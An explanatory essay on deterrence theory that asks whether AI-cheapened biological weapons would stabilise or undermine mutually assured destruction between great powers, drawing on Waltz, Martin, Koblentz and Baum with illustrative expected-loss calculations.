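# AI-enabled biological weapons and mutually assured destruction between great powers

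## What mutually assured destruction requires

Mutually assured destruction (MAD) is a condition in which each of two rivals can destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike, so neither gains by attacking. Strategists use the term mainly for the Cold War nuclear standoff between the United States and the Soviet Union. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) says that the relative peace between nuclear-armed states in the twentieth century arguably relied in part on MAD.

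A biological weapon consists of a disease-causing organism or a toxin intended to cause harm, and the means of delivering it. The worst could in principle kill about as many people as a nuclear bomb, and they cost far less to make. If artificial intelligence further reduced the cost and skill required, many more states might be able to threaten a rival's whole population. These states might not restrain one another as the nuclear powers have, because the nuclear standoff depended on more than the destructiveness of the weapons.

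### How the nuclear balance arose

The idea of deterrence predates nuclear weapons. Freedman's *Introduction* to a 2021 volume on the subject traces it to criminology and to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who supposed that criminals weigh the likely punishment against the profits of the crime. Similarly, one state deters another from taking some step by convincing it that the costs will exceed the gains. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic weapons, the strategist Bernard Brodie and his co-authors argued that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could feel safe unless an atomic attack by one was certain to bring a devastating counterattack by the other. According to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary for most of the 1960s, later adopted this view.

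The Soviet Union tested an atomic device in August 1949, and both it and the United States then developed hydrogen bombs, which were roughly a thousand times more powerful than atomic bombs. Many people assumed that two such arsenals would more or less automatically deter both sides from attacking. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer compared the two countries to two scorpions in a bottle.

Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the American research organisation RAND, thought this was badly wrong. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) disputed a journalist's claim that ten American hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would be enough to make a Soviet attack folly, even if the Russians had ten thousand warheads and a missile for each. The bombers would be on the ground when the missiles arrived. Wohlstetter estimated that even if the ten were dispersed to separate sites in extremely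 strong shelters, the odds of one surviving would be about one in a million.

In his account, deterrence depends on the ability to strike second. He listed six things a retaliatory force must do: operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past air defences, and destroy its target despite shelters and evacuation. Retaliation fails if the force fails at any one of these.

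A force has second-strike capability if it could survive a surprise attack and still inflict unacceptable damage on the attacker. Freedman credits missile-carrying submarines, which are very hard to find at sea, with doing the most to secure this capability. In his *Mutual Deterrence* speech of September 1967, McNamara listed the US force as 1,000 Minuteman missile launchers below ground, 41 Polaris submarines with 656 launchers, and about 600 long-range bombers. The forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, averaging over a megaton each. He said 400 of these weapons would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. A Soviet attack that eliminated four-fifths of the alert weapons would still have left about 440, more than McNamara thought he needed.

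The political scientist Stephen Van Evera writes in *Weapons of Mass Destruction and World Politics*, a set of lecture notes, that the United States and the Soviet Union would each have preferred to deny the other a second-strike capability but could not. He attributes this to nuclear weapons being so light, cheap and easy to hide for the damage they do that protecting them is much easier than destroying them. A larger arsenal is also more likely to leave enough warheads for retaliation. A strike that destroys 99 percent of a 100-warhead arsenal leaves one warhead, while an equally efficient strike on 10,000 leaves 100. For that reason, Van Evera considers the nuclear competition between India and Pakistan, which have smaller arsenals, more dangerous than the Soviet-American one was.

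### Four conditions

Mutually assured destruction requires weapons that do enormous and predictable damage, forces that survive a first strike, no effective defence, and an attacker whom the victim can identify. Koblentz's *Pathogens as Weapons* (2003) attributes the political effect of nuclear weapons to their reliability, the lack of effective defences and the availability of survivable delivery systems, as well as to their power. Van Evera's notes add that a nuclear actor must have "a clear return address", meaning territory that it controls, and must be unable to use its weapons anonymously.

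Mutually assured destruction requires weapons with predictable effects. Through decades of tests and physics research, experts documented how much heat, radiation and blast a nuclear weapon produces and what each does to people and equipment. A leader tempted to attack therefore had little room for wishful thinking about the physical result, although Van Evera points out that leaders could still misjudge each other's will.

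The condition about defence is needed because city defences could make striking first look survivable, however peaceful they seem. A shield too thin to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles an enemy had left after a surprise strike. Van Evera therefore counts city defences as half of a first-strike system. At the summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, McNamara tried to explain to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why missile defences were destabilising; the National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused". The technology was also poor, and the Office of the Historian at the US State Department records widespread agreement within the American government that a missile defence could not fully protect the country.

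Identifying a nuclear attacker took little extra effort, because the origin of bombers and missiles was visible. Even so, catalytic war was a concern in the 1960s. In a catalytic war, a third party secretly provokes two states into fighting, for example by striking one superpower and making the attack look like the other's work. Koblentz says this fear faded in the 1970s, partly because the Nonproliferation Treaty slowed the spread of nuclear weapons and partly because new warning systems let the superpowers detect and track aircraft and missiles.

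### Punishment, denial and stability

MAD is a form of deterrence by punishment, which discourages an attack by threatening severe retaliation. The United States could use its Polaris submarines to destroy Soviet cities in response to an attack, but not to shield its own cities from one. Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making it likely to fail. NATO pursued it in Europe by fielding conventional forces meant to stop a Soviet-led invasion.

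Mazarr, in *Understanding Deterrence*, a chapter in the same volume as Freedman's, reports that most classic studies consider denial more reliable than punishment. An aggressor can easily see troops in its path, but it may convince itself that the defender won't carry out a punishment that invites further escalation. The superpowers had no good means of denial against hydrogen bombs, so they relied on punishment. Denial is more feasible against disease because vaccines can protect people before an attack.

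The broader aim is strategic stability, in which rivals have little incentive to strike first in a crisis or to build up arms in peacetime. Stability in a crisis depends on forces that can survive a first strike. In the late 1950s American bombers were concentrated on fewer than forty bases in the NATO countries, by Wohlstetter's estimate. If both sides keep their forces that exposed, each knows that whoever strikes first may disarm the other, so in a crisis the fear of being attacked becomes a reason to attack. Horowitz and colleagues quote the economist Thomas Schelling's test that the balance is stable only when neither side, by striking first, can destroy the other's ability to strike back.

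Arms-race stability concerns the slower process of procuring weapons. In the 1960s, American intelligence was at first unsure of the purpose of a Soviet installation called the Tallinn system. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers, cited it as proof of hostile intent and as grounds for fully developing an American missile defence, Nike-X. With more information, analysts concluded that Tallinn was weak and posed no major threat to America's ability to retaliate, according to the Office of the Historian. The episode illustrates the security dilemma, in which one state arms because another's defensive measures look threatening.

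Arms-race stability and crisis stability can conflict. If Van Evera is right about large arsenals, the wasteful Cold War build-up also made a first strike less tempting.

### The attacker's calculation

Strategists often compress all this into an inequality. Howard, in *Nuclear Weapons are the Only Weapons Suitable for Strategic Deterrence by Punishment*, a student essay, gives a version that the political scientist Susan Martin drew from the work of Glenn Snyder. It compares the costs of attacking, multiplied by the likelihood of suffering them, with the benefits, multiplied by the likelihood of obtaining them. In its simplest form, deterrence holds when

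pC > B

Here p is the attacker's estimate of the probability of retaliation, and C is the attacker's loss if retaliation occurs. B is what the attacker expects to gain by attacking rather than holding back, allowing for the chance that the attack fails. Deterrence by punishment raises p or C, while deterrence by denial lowers B.

Some made-up numbers show how the conditions for MAD affect deterrence. Suppose B, the attacker's gain, is 10. If retaliation would inflict a loss of 1,000, any probability of retaliation, p, above 1 percent is enough to deter. If the loss would be only 50, p has to exceed 20 percent. For retaliation to succeed, the victim's weapons must survive, the victim must identify the attacker, its leaders must give the order, and the weapons must get through. If each step has a 90 percent chance, given success at the earlier ones, p is about 66 percent, which is enough to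 deter in both cases. If the chance of identifying the attacker falls to 10 percent, p drops to about 7 percent, which is still enough when the loss would be 1,000 but not when it would be 50.

This is one way to understand what Freedman calls existential deterrence, the idea that the mere existence of usable nuclear weapons induces caution. During the Cold War, few people could describe a sensible decision to start a nuclear war on an ally's behalf, so p looked small. But C was so large that the remaining risk of events getting out of control may have been enough to deter.

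The formula does not cover every way deterrence can fail. All three quantities are the attacker's beliefs, and misperception can make them wrong. A threat the attacker does not take seriously has no effect, even if the missiles are real. Accidents involve no calculation. Freedman mentions rogue orders and faulty warning systems, and Horowitz and colleagues distinguish accidental escalation, where a malfunction or human error produces an act the state never intended, from inadvertent escalation, where a state acts deliberately without knowing that it is crossing a rival's red line. Some leaders also do not weigh costs in the expected way, because they are indifferent to casualties, prize conquest above almost everything, or fail to see the punishment coming. Koblentz has terrorists in mind first, but he also includes states, and his best example of a state is Japan in December 1941.

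### Biological weapons and the ban on them

Koblentz writes that a biological attack could, under the right conditions, kill as many people as a nuclear device. He cites an estimate by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, of up to 3 million casualties from one attack. But unlike a nuclear weapon, a biological weapon leaves factories and railways standing, and McNamara's measure of assured destruction included destroying half of Soviet industry. Its effects also vary with the weather and other circumstances, and no state has the operational experience to forecast them with confidence.

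The effects of a biological attack are also delayed. An infection typically takes several days to produce symptoms, and the first symptoms of most of the relevant diseases are common to many illnesses, so the target state may not realise for some time that it has been attacked. The delay also gives doctors a chance to respond.

Contagion matters a great deal for strategy because an attack with a contagious agent, such as smallpox or plague, could spread well beyond its original target and cause blowback, meaning harm to the attacker's own population or forces. Anthrax does not normally pass from person to person, so its harm is largely limited to those exposed in the attack itself.

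A nuclear power that suffered a biological attack could retaliate with nuclear weapons rather than biological ones. C would then be as large as it is in nuclear deterrence, and any weakness would lie in p. A state that could retaliate only with biological weapons would have to worry about both C and p.

International law treats nuclear and biological weapons very differently. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of biological weapons in war. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975, also prohibits states from developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or retaining them. It does not prohibit research, and it permits work with dangerous agents for protective or other peaceful purposes without defining those purposes. Much of biotechnology is dual-use, meaning usable for both peaceful and hostile purposes, and the treaty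 has no verification system. Because of this ban, a party to the BWC cannot announce a biological deterrent without admitting that it has violated the treaty, whereas McNamara could list US nuclear forces in a speech in San Francisco.

People who accept most of these facts still draw different conclusions from them. Koblentz describes and disputes Martin's argument that biological weapons will make states more cautious because even small countries could use them to deter threats to their vital interests. Koblentz holds that they undermine deterrence, because retaliation with them is too uncertain to count as assured and an attacker may hope to stay anonymous. Others expect little to change because states do not want such weapons, which Schelling once dismissed as "ridiculous weapons that nobody is interested in having".

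## The case that biological deterrents would make states more cautious

Martin made this case in 2002. She considered whether states would want biological weapons for fighting enemy forces on the battlefield or for deterring attack by threatening a devastating reply. She argued that, despite recent scientific advances, the weapons are poorly suited to the battlefield and appeal to states as deterrents.

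Martin accepted that the effects of a biological attack are harder to predict than those of a nuclear one. But she thought the potential destruction was so great that even a small chance of successful biological retaliation should deter an attack on a state's vital interests. The restriction to vital interests matters because a government might plausibly retaliate with biological weapons if it faced conquest, but nobody would expect it to do so in a dispute over fishing rights.

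Finally, Martin predicted that the spread of biological weapons might bring a "biological revolution" comparable to the "nuclear revolution", the scholarly term for the effect of nuclear weapons on relations among the major powers. As Koblentz summarises her view, even small states could keep major powers from intervening against them. Because biological weapons are easier to acquire than nuclear ones, more countries would benefit, and the effect on international affairs would be even greater.

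The argument is strongest when the attack to be deterred is open, such as an invasion, because the victim knows whom to punish. The source of a biological attack is harder to identify, so a threat that protects a small state from invasion may do much less to protect it from an anonymous outbreak.

### Waltz on nuclear weapons and caution

Martin's reasoning resembles an older argument about nuclear weapons by Kenneth Waltz, a theorist of international relations. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Waltz (1981) argued that more nuclear states need not mean more danger, contrary to common belief. In his account, states must provide for their own security because no higher authority protects them, and they act more carefully when they expect war to do them great harm. Britain and France expected an easy victory over Russia in 1853 and 1854, and they blundered into the Crimean War with little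 information. Kennedy and Khrushchev were far more careful in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when they faced possible annihilation.

Uncertainty can encourage leaders to start a conventional war, because they know that even defeat will usually bring limited suffering. Waltz thought nuclear weapons made uncertainty a reason for caution, because "in a nuclear world, one is uncertain about surviving or being annihilated." An attacker also can't rely on a disarming strike. During the Cuban crisis, the US Tactical Air Command promised to destroy 90 percent of the Soviet missiles on the island but would not guarantee all of them. Waltz concluded that a state with a small arsenal could deter one with a large arsenal, because the larger power need only believe that a few warheads might survive. A minor power might deploy ten real weapons and ten dummies and let its enemies guess that it had more.

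Waltz expected weak states to become especially cautious. He suggested that a nuclear-armed Libya would have to be careful even about what it said, because the victim of someone else's anonymous attack might blame Libya and strike it. He later used Iraq as the example instead, writing that a nuclear Iraq would be more cautious than a non-nuclear one, according to The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*. The same could apply to biological weapons, since every state known to own them would be a suspect after any unexplained outbreak. This gives owners a reason to behave well, although the state that suffers retaliation in Waltz's example is innocent.

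The argument does not carry over easily from nuclear weapons to biological ones. Waltz thought errors in estimating nuclear damage hardly mattered, because losing one city, two or ten would all be terrible. By contrast, he thought conventional threats deter badly because the damage is "distant, limited, and problematic". Biological retaliation might be catastrophic or achieve very little, and the damage would be delayed either way. By Waltz's reasoning, biological weapons therefore fall somewhere between nuclear and conventional ones, and Martin's conclusion follows only if they are close enough to nuclear weapons.

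### How small a chance is enough?

By the inequality pC > B, an attacker that stands to gain 10 and risks losing 1,000 is deterred if it sees more than a 1 percent chance of retaliation. Even a defender whose retaliation would fail 95 times out of 100 imposes an expected loss of 50, five times what the attacker could gain. This example illustrates Martin's claim that a large enough C makes up for a very low p.

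The calculation assumes that C is known, but for biological weapons it is uncertain. Suppose that a reply, if it comes, has a 10 percent chance of causing the attacker a loss of 1,000, a 60 percent chance of causing a loss of 50, and a 30 percent chance of doing no harm. The average loss is then 100 + 30 + 0 = 130, and the threshold rises from 1 percent to about 8 percent, so deterrence still looks achievable.

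However, 100 of those 130 points come from the worst outcome, which has a 10 percent chance. An attacker that takes this outcome seriously will hold back even when the odds of retaliation are quite low. A more optimistic attacker might consider only the other two outcomes. Its average expected loss would then be about 33 points, and it would hold back only if it saw at least a 30 percent chance of retaliation. Nuclear weapons leave much less room for this kind of optimism. Martin's argument therefore depends heavily on how leaders think about unlikely disasters. Waltz's nuclear examples don't settle that, because disaster was a likely result if those weapons went off.

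The threshold also rises with B, the benefit of attacking. Suppose the attacker sees a 30 percent chance that, if it waits, its rival will strike first and inflict a loss of 1,000. If attacking now would remove that danger entirely, the benefit of attacking rises from 10 to 310. Even if the rival's weapon were perfectly reliable, the chance of retaliation would have to exceed 31 percent to deter the attack. The 1 percent figure therefore applies only when the attacker does not fear a first strike, and weapons that work best by surprise could create that fear.

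### Baum's proposal for the nuclear powers

Seth Baum, executive director of the think tank Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, took biological deterrence seriously because of a different worry. *Winter-Safe Deterrence* (Baum, 2015) started from nuclear winter, the cooling that would follow if smoke from burning cities rose into the stratosphere and blocked sunlight. The scenario climate scientists had studied most was a war in which India and Pakistan each used 50 Hiroshima-sized weapons. Such a war would lower temperatures by about 1.25°C within the first year, and one analysis put at least two billion people at risk of starvation.

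Baum proposed a global limit of about 50 nuclear weapons at a time when the world had about 16,000. He did not expect the nuclear powers to accept this unless something else met their deterrence needs. He therefore looked for "winter-safe deterrence", meaning military force that could meet those needs without risking a catastrophic nuclear winter.

He considered small nuclear arsenals, conventional forces, neutron bombs, chemical and biological weapons, cyber weapons and electromagnetic weapons. He ruled out contagious biological weapons because they could themselves cause a global catastrophe. But he ranked non-contagious ones among the most promising options for threatening large populations, since their effects would be mainly local. Neutron bombs, which kill mostly by radiation, were the other leading option, if detonated high enough to start few fires.

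Baum also listed serious drawbacks. Civil defence would work better against retaliation than against a surprise attack, because a country that had just attacked would be expecting a reply. That would reward whoever struck first and make war more likely. The delay before symptoms might also let an attacker stay anonymous. If great powers relied on biological weapons, other states and groups might want them too. Baum called his conclusions tentative and advised governments not to act on them without much more study.

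His proposal requires biological weapons to be a stronger deterrent than Martin's argument does. A small state with no deterrent gains something from any chance that it could retaliate devastatingly. A nuclear power that gives up most of its warheads gains only if the replacement deters about as well as the warheads did, or if the lower risk of nuclear winter makes up for the weaker deterrence.

The response was mostly hostile. In *On winter-safe deterrence and biological weapons*, Koblentz, Furmanski and colleagues debated the proposal with Baum on the website of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in March and April 2015. Koblentz argued that biological weapons make poor deterrents because their effects are uncertain, defences against them exist, and a state has to keep them secret. Secrecy is necessary partly because of those defences, since a state that describes its weapon to make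 a threat credible helps its enemy prepare vaccines and treatments. The superpowers could show off their missiles because doing so didn't help the other side stop them. Koblentz agreed with Baum that biological weapons could survive a first strike, since this depends mainly on the delivery system.

Baum asked whether advances in biotechnology might remove these flaws. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies past weapons programmes, thought this unlikely, because living organisms mutate and respond unpredictably to handling. Koblentz replied that the same advances would improve detection and medicine. Martin Furmanski, a doctor and medical historian, objected that laboratory results had repeatedly failed to predict how such weapons behaved outside the laboratory, and that there is no ethical way to test a lethal one on people. These answers are more than a decade old, and AI has changed biology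 considerably since then. Furmanski's objection may have held up best, because the missing evidence would have to come from unethical human testing.

Baum wrote in *Debate Page*, his record of the controversy, that the discussion had changed his mind and that non-contagious biological weapons were "not so promising after all". His reversal is significant evidence against replacing nuclear arsenals with these weapons, because he had been the most prominent advocate of doing so. It is weaker evidence against Martin's position, since she never claimed that biological retaliation was assured. She and Koblentz agree that such retaliation might fail, but disagree about whether the threat of it would still be enough to deter.

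### A fallback for a state that is behind in AI

The reasoning of Waltz, Martin and Baum can be extended to a situation involving AI that now looks more pressing. None of them was writing about AI or took this position, so the extension is an inference from their work.

Suppose a nuclear-armed state is falling behind a rival in AI. It fears that the rival will learn to track its submarines and mobile missiles, and that improved missile defences will stop any missiles that survive a first strike. It can't catch up in AI, and a much larger nuclear force would take years to build. A hidden biological arsenal might look like a cheap way to keep some threat of retaliation.

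States have had similar fears before. Baum describes Russian and Chinese concern that fast, accurate American missiles with conventional warheads could someday destroy most of a nuclear arsenal, leaving missile defences to intercept the rest. Waltz listed seven reasons why countries want nuclear weapons, and two closely fit this case: fear of an adversary's present or future conventional strength, and the hope of avoiding a ruinous arms race at an affordable price. A state that feared an adversary's strength in AI would have much the same motive.

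The fallback would not have to be reliable to make up for a weakened nuclear deterrent. Suppose the rival believes it has a 99.5 percent chance of eliminating the state's nuclear forces. If it would gain 10 from attacking and lose 1,000 if the state retaliated, its expected loss is only 5, so nuclear deterrence fails. A biological reserve with a 2 percent chance of inflicting an equal loss would raise the total chance of retaliation to about 2.5 percent and the expected loss to about 25, so the attack would no longer be worthwhile.

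This is probably the best argument for biological deterrence today, but the numbers don't show how well the rival could defend itself. Because the rival is ahead in AI, it is also likely to be ahead in detecting outbreaks and developing medicines. In the 2015 debate, Koblentz observed that limiting the damage from a biological attack is most feasible for large, advanced states facing less sophisticated enemies. The state with the most reason to want the fallback would therefore be aiming it at the opponent best able to defend itself, and the 2 percent could shrink to almost nothing.

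It is also unclear whether the fallback would be cheap. Koblentz cites a 1991 American intelligence estimate that Iraq's entire programme cost $100–200 million. But Ben Ouagrham-Gormley put Soviet spending at about $35 billion over the last 20 years of a programme that never produced the new agents it was meant to develop. That figure would be a poor guide if AI made success much less expensive, but similar costs may still be a risk if the main obstacles are organisation and hands-on skill.

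The state would also have to let its rival know that the weapon existed, without openly admitting to a violation of the BWC. Deliberate ambiguity might be enough. Waltz pointed out that Egypt could not tell whether Israel had zero, ten or twenty nuclear warheads, and he thought such doubt would discourage an attack. But hinting at a weapon can also provoke an attack. States may be tempted to strike a hostile country before its new weapons are ready, as Israel did when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear facility in June 1981. Waltz discussed this temptation but thought such strikes accomplish little. A rival that already believed its nuclear advantage was temporary might disagree, and rumours of a biological reserve would give it a reason to attack sooner.

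### What would have to be true

Biological weapons would make the world more cautious only if they helped defenders more than aggressors, which is why Martin's opening claim about the battlefield matters. If the weapons are useless for conquest, their spread strengthens only the states that want to be left alone. Koblentz rejects the claim. He thinks biological weapons may be most useful against supply networks and command centres behind the front, and he notes that the United States, the Soviet Union and Iraq all developed doctrines for such attacks. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account of the same history gives Martin more support. She says the American military never fully integrated the weapons into its doctrine, and that Soviet officers considered them unreliable and worried about infecting their own troops. Armies evidently wanted the option but did not much trust it, so Martin's premise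 is plausible but not secure. More predictable weapons would strengthen Martin's case for deterrence but weaken her premise that they are useless for conquest.

Waltz called the slow spread of nuclear weapons fortunate, because rapid changes in international conditions can be unsettling. He also expected the least stable governments to be the least likely to start a nuclear programme, since it needs years of sustained work by capable administrators and engineers. If AI made biological weapons cheap and quick to develop, it would remove both of these safeguards. Waltz's argument for nuclear weapons did not rely on the easy access that makes Martin's revolution possible.

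Finally, the owners would have to prevent accidental or unauthorised use. Waltz required this of a deterrent force, and he trusted new nuclear states to manage it because they would have every incentive to. The political scientist Scott Sagan debated the point with him in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a later book with the same title as Waltz's paper, and argued that more nuclear states would make the world less stable. An Arms Control Wonk blog post, *Kenneth Waltz* (2009), calls the debate an unfair fight because Sagan has to be right only once while Waltz has to be right every time.

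The risk of disaster grows with the number of states that own a deterrent. If each had a 0.5 percent chance per year of a disastrous accident or miscalculation, independent of the others, nine owners would face about a 4 percent chance per year of at least one, and thirty would face about 14 percent. Biological weapons also add the risk that a contagious agent escapes from a laboratory, an accident with no close nuclear equivalent. Furmanski warned in 2015 that this risk would rise as secret laboratories multiplied without inspection. Caution among leaders does little to prevent such an escape, because it can happen without any decision to attack.

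## The case that biological weapons undermine deterrence

Koblentz's *Pathogens as Weapons* is the fullest reply to Martin. Koblentz argues that states cannot rely on biological weapons to deter an attack, and that threats of retaliation do little to stop others from using them. Malet and Rogers (2010), in *Biological Weapons and Security Dilemmas*, call assured destruction with such weapons "highly unlikely" because the target can defend itself. Unlike Koblentz, they think the old threat of massive retaliation still works against states that might use biological weapons.

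### From uncertain effects to secrecy

Koblentz sets a strict standard for deterrence, requiring that the victim of a surprise attack be able to count on its second-strike capability. Biological weapons make that doubtful because their effects are unpredictable. The uncertainty is worse for the defender, which may have to retaliate whenever and wherever it still can, while a state planning a first strike can wait for favourable conditions and pick its target.

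Defences add to the doubt because an aggressor can prepare for retaliation, as Baum also noted. Koblentz's example is the American plan of December 2002 to vaccinate nearly a million soldiers, health officials and medical workers against smallpox before the invasion of Iraq. By late 2003 the military had vaccinated more than 500,000 people, but the civilian campaign had reached fewer than 40,000 of its intended 440,000. These results support Koblentz only in part, because deterrence by punishment threatens cities, and American cities were about as exposed as before.

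Koblentz also believes that biological warfare strongly favours the attacker. By his figures, a new vaccine costs $300–400 million and takes eight to ten years, far longer than it takes to develop a weapon. The attacker's advantage is consistent with his point about defences because it depends on surprise, which a retaliating state no longer has.

Surprise in turn requires secrecy, and a secret weapon cannot deter anyone. Koblentz gives two examples. North Korea reportedly behaved aggressively in the late 1960s because it thought its new chemical and biological weapons would discourage a strong American response. The United States did not know about the weapons and responded forcefully. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq kept a hidden reserve of missiles with chemical and biological warheads, but Israel and the United States learned of it only in 1995, so it could not deter them. Iraq's secrecy also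 failed to prevent countermeasures, because the Americans already knew enough about its main biological agents to vaccinate some of their troops.

The step from surprise to secrecy is probably the weakest in the argument, because a state could reveal that it has a biological weapon without revealing which one. Koblentz's objection that a credible threat gives away too much is convincing if the state has one or two well-known agents, but less so if it might have any of a large number, because the enemy then learns little from knowing that a weapon exists.

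He does allow that the weapons might deter other biological attacks, or add something to a state's overall power to deter.

### Why biological attacks are hard to deter

Koblentz also argues that as more actors become able to acquire biological weapons, it becomes more likely that one of them will be indifferent to punishment or will misjudge its opponents. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment estimated that more than 100 states were capable of developing these weapons. Iraq went from research to production in five years, about half the time a nuclear weapon typically takes.

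Koblentz expects biological weapons to appeal mainly to states that want to overturn the existing order. The treaty ban discourages states content with their position, surprise helps attackers more than defenders, and an aggressor may want to capture cities and factories undamaged. He compares the weapons to sword canes and concealed knives. A nineteenth-century newspaper, quoted by the political scientist Robert Jervis, said that anyone who carries one "has prepared himself for homicide", because they are no use for defence.

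As evidence, he writes that in the twentieth century the state that started the fighting was always the first to use lethal chemical weapons. This fits poorly with Martin's expectation that biological weapons will mainly serve defenders. But the evidence covers only wars in which chemical weapons were used. It leaves out any wars they prevented, so it can't show that they never deterred anyone.

An attacker may also hope to stay anonymous. Koblentz notes that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released biological agents about a dozen times in the early 1990s, and nobody noticed until its leaders' trial years later. However, the cult had used harmless strains by mistake, and an attack without victims is easy to miss. His other example is the anthrax letters of 2001, whose sender the FBI had not identified when he wrote. The FBI later named Bruce Ivins, a US government scientist, and Malet and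 Rogers say that the known properties of his laboratory's strain made it possible to trace him. Identifying an attacker years later may be too late for a government that must decide during a crisis whether to retaliate.

*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) raises the possibility that AI could make attacks even harder to attribute. It could lead to weapons whose origin is very hard to trace, including biological weapons that take a long time to produce symptoms. Someone could also use AI to spread disinformation about who was responsible.

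False evidence is especially dangerous because it could set off a catalytic war, in which a third party provokes two states into fighting each other. Koblentz notes that disease had no equivalent of the superpowers' early-warning systems. He imagines a hostile state or terrorist group attacking American forces in the Middle East and leaving evidence that points to another country. The same deception could work on two nuclear powers already close to war if an outbreak began among one side's troops.

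A government known to retaliate quickly and on thin evidence is better at deterring a direct attack, but it is also easier to manipulate into attacking the wrong country, which is how a catalytic war would start. It can reduce this risk only by getting better at identifying attackers or accepting a slower response, not by making stronger threats.

Major powers need to worry about this too. Koblentz observes that nearly all the nuclear powers developed biological weapons at some point, and that a biological attack in a regional war would probably involve a major power's ally.

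### Pressure to strike first

If a government can't count on deterring an attack, it may try to destroy the weapon beforehand. Koblentz expects biological weapons to encourage both preventive strikes, which aim to stop an enemy from acquiring a capability, and pre-emptive strikes, which respond to an attack that seems imminent.

Koblentz's example is the American cruise missile strike on the al-Shifa pharmaceutical plant in Sudan on August 20, 1998. A 1995 presidential directive had called it "unacceptable" for terrorists to acquire nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and American officials believed the plant was linked to al-Qaeda's efforts to make chemical weapons. Some in the administration doubted the intelligence and the legal justification. According to an account Koblentz quotes, the national security adviser, Sandy Berger, asked what they would say if they left the plant alone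 and someone then released nerve gas in the New York subway.

This reasoning could justify attacking almost any suspicious factory, because the imagined disaster is so much worse than the harm done by a mistaken strike. Biological facilities are particularly easy to suspect wrongly because so much of their equipment has both civilian and military uses. In 2003 American intelligence agencies believed that Iraq had an active biological weapons programme, larger than the one it had in 1991. After the invasion, the CIA described two trailers as the best evidence so far of this programme, but the State Department's analysts and others disputed this.

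Al-Shifa is still weak evidence about how great powers would treat each other. The United States feared a chemical attack by a terrorist group, and Sudan couldn't retaliate in any serious way. A strike on a laboratory in a nuclear-armed country would risk nuclear war, so a government would need to be far surer of its intelligence, and far more frightened, before ordering one.

Rivals afraid to bomb each other's laboratories could use less aggressive methods. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Defining the Palette of Biodeterrence* recommends "deterrence by disruption", interfering with an adversary's biological weapons programme to delay, degrade or prevent it. The methods it describes include tracking the spread of key technologies and putting safeguards into scientific research. These are much less dangerous than cruise missiles, but deterrence by disruption also includes "operational"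 measures, which the targeted rival might struggle to distinguish from the start of an attack.

### Four things that must go right

The inequality pC > B helps show where Koblentz and Martin disagree. Here p is still the product of the chances that each step of retaliation succeeds, but with a biological weapon, overcoming the attacker's defences becomes a separate step.

The table uses invented numbers for a would-be attacker's estimates. The attacker again stands to gain 10 and risks losing 1,000, so p must exceed 1 percent to deter it. The last column replaces the victim's biological weapon with a nuclear one.

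| | Baseline | Hard to attribute | Hard to attribute, nuclear reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim attributes the attack | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Victim decides to retaliate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weapon survives and arrives | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Defences fail to blunt it | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| p | 3% | 0.3% | 2.25% |
| Expected loss | 30 | 3 | 22.5 |

In the baseline case, the weapon has only a 12 percent chance of arriving and getting past the defences. That is too low to count as assured destruction, but the attacker still expects to lose three times what it could gain. Koblentz's points about uncertain effects and defences are therefore not enough to refute Martin, whose argument requires only a small chance of disaster. If the attacker invades openly, attribution is certain and p rises to 6 percent.

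Anonymity weakens her argument far more. If the chance of attribution falls from 50 percent to 5 percent, p falls to 0.3 percent and the attack looks worthwhile. With the other estimates unchanged, deterrence fails once the chance of attribution drops below about 17 percent. A drop of more than two-thirds in any of the four chances would have the same effect, but the chance of attribution seems most likely to fall that far, because an attacker can choose a method that hides its identity.

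Martin and Koblentz are partly discussing different attacks. Martin has in mind a large state invading a small one, while Koblentz's worst cases involve an attacker that nobody can identify.

The last column matters most for relations between great powers. A nuclear weapon is much more likely to reach its target, so p stays above 1 percent even when attribution is unlikely. But this result assumes a 50 percent chance that leaders would order a nuclear strike in response to a disease. If the attacker put that chance at 20 percent, p would be 0.9 percent and deterrence would narrowly fail.

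The exact formula makes little difference. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026), which models a coalition's response to an attack, assumes that an attacker enjoys its gain only if nobody retaliates. The expected payoff is then (1 − p)B − pC, and the threshold for p becomes B/(B + C), or 0.99 percent with these numbers. The attacker's own estimates matter much more, so excellent forensic laboratories do not make a victim safer if its enemy believes it can get away with the attack.

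### What cheapness adds

So far the calculation has involved one attacker and one victim. If AI made biological weapons cheap, there could be dozens of owners. Suppose that each has a 1 percent chance per year of using its weapon or losing control of it, twice the risk in the earlier example of nine and thirty owners. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one such event in a year with n holders is

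1 − 0.99ⁿ

This comes to about 10 percent with 10 holders and 39 percent with 50. Over ten years, if nothing changed, it would be about 63 percent with 10 holders and over 99 percent with 50. Not every event would be a catastrophe.

The assumption of independence is unrealistic. A major war or a flaw in widely used laboratory equipment could raise the risk for many holders at once. If the average annual risk per holder stayed at 1 percent, this clustering would make the chance of at least one failure in a year lower than the formula gives. In the extreme case, where all 50 holders fail together or not at all, that chance would be 1 percent, but a year with any failures would have 50. The expected number of failures is 0.5 per year either way, so clustering means more years with no failures and some years with many more.

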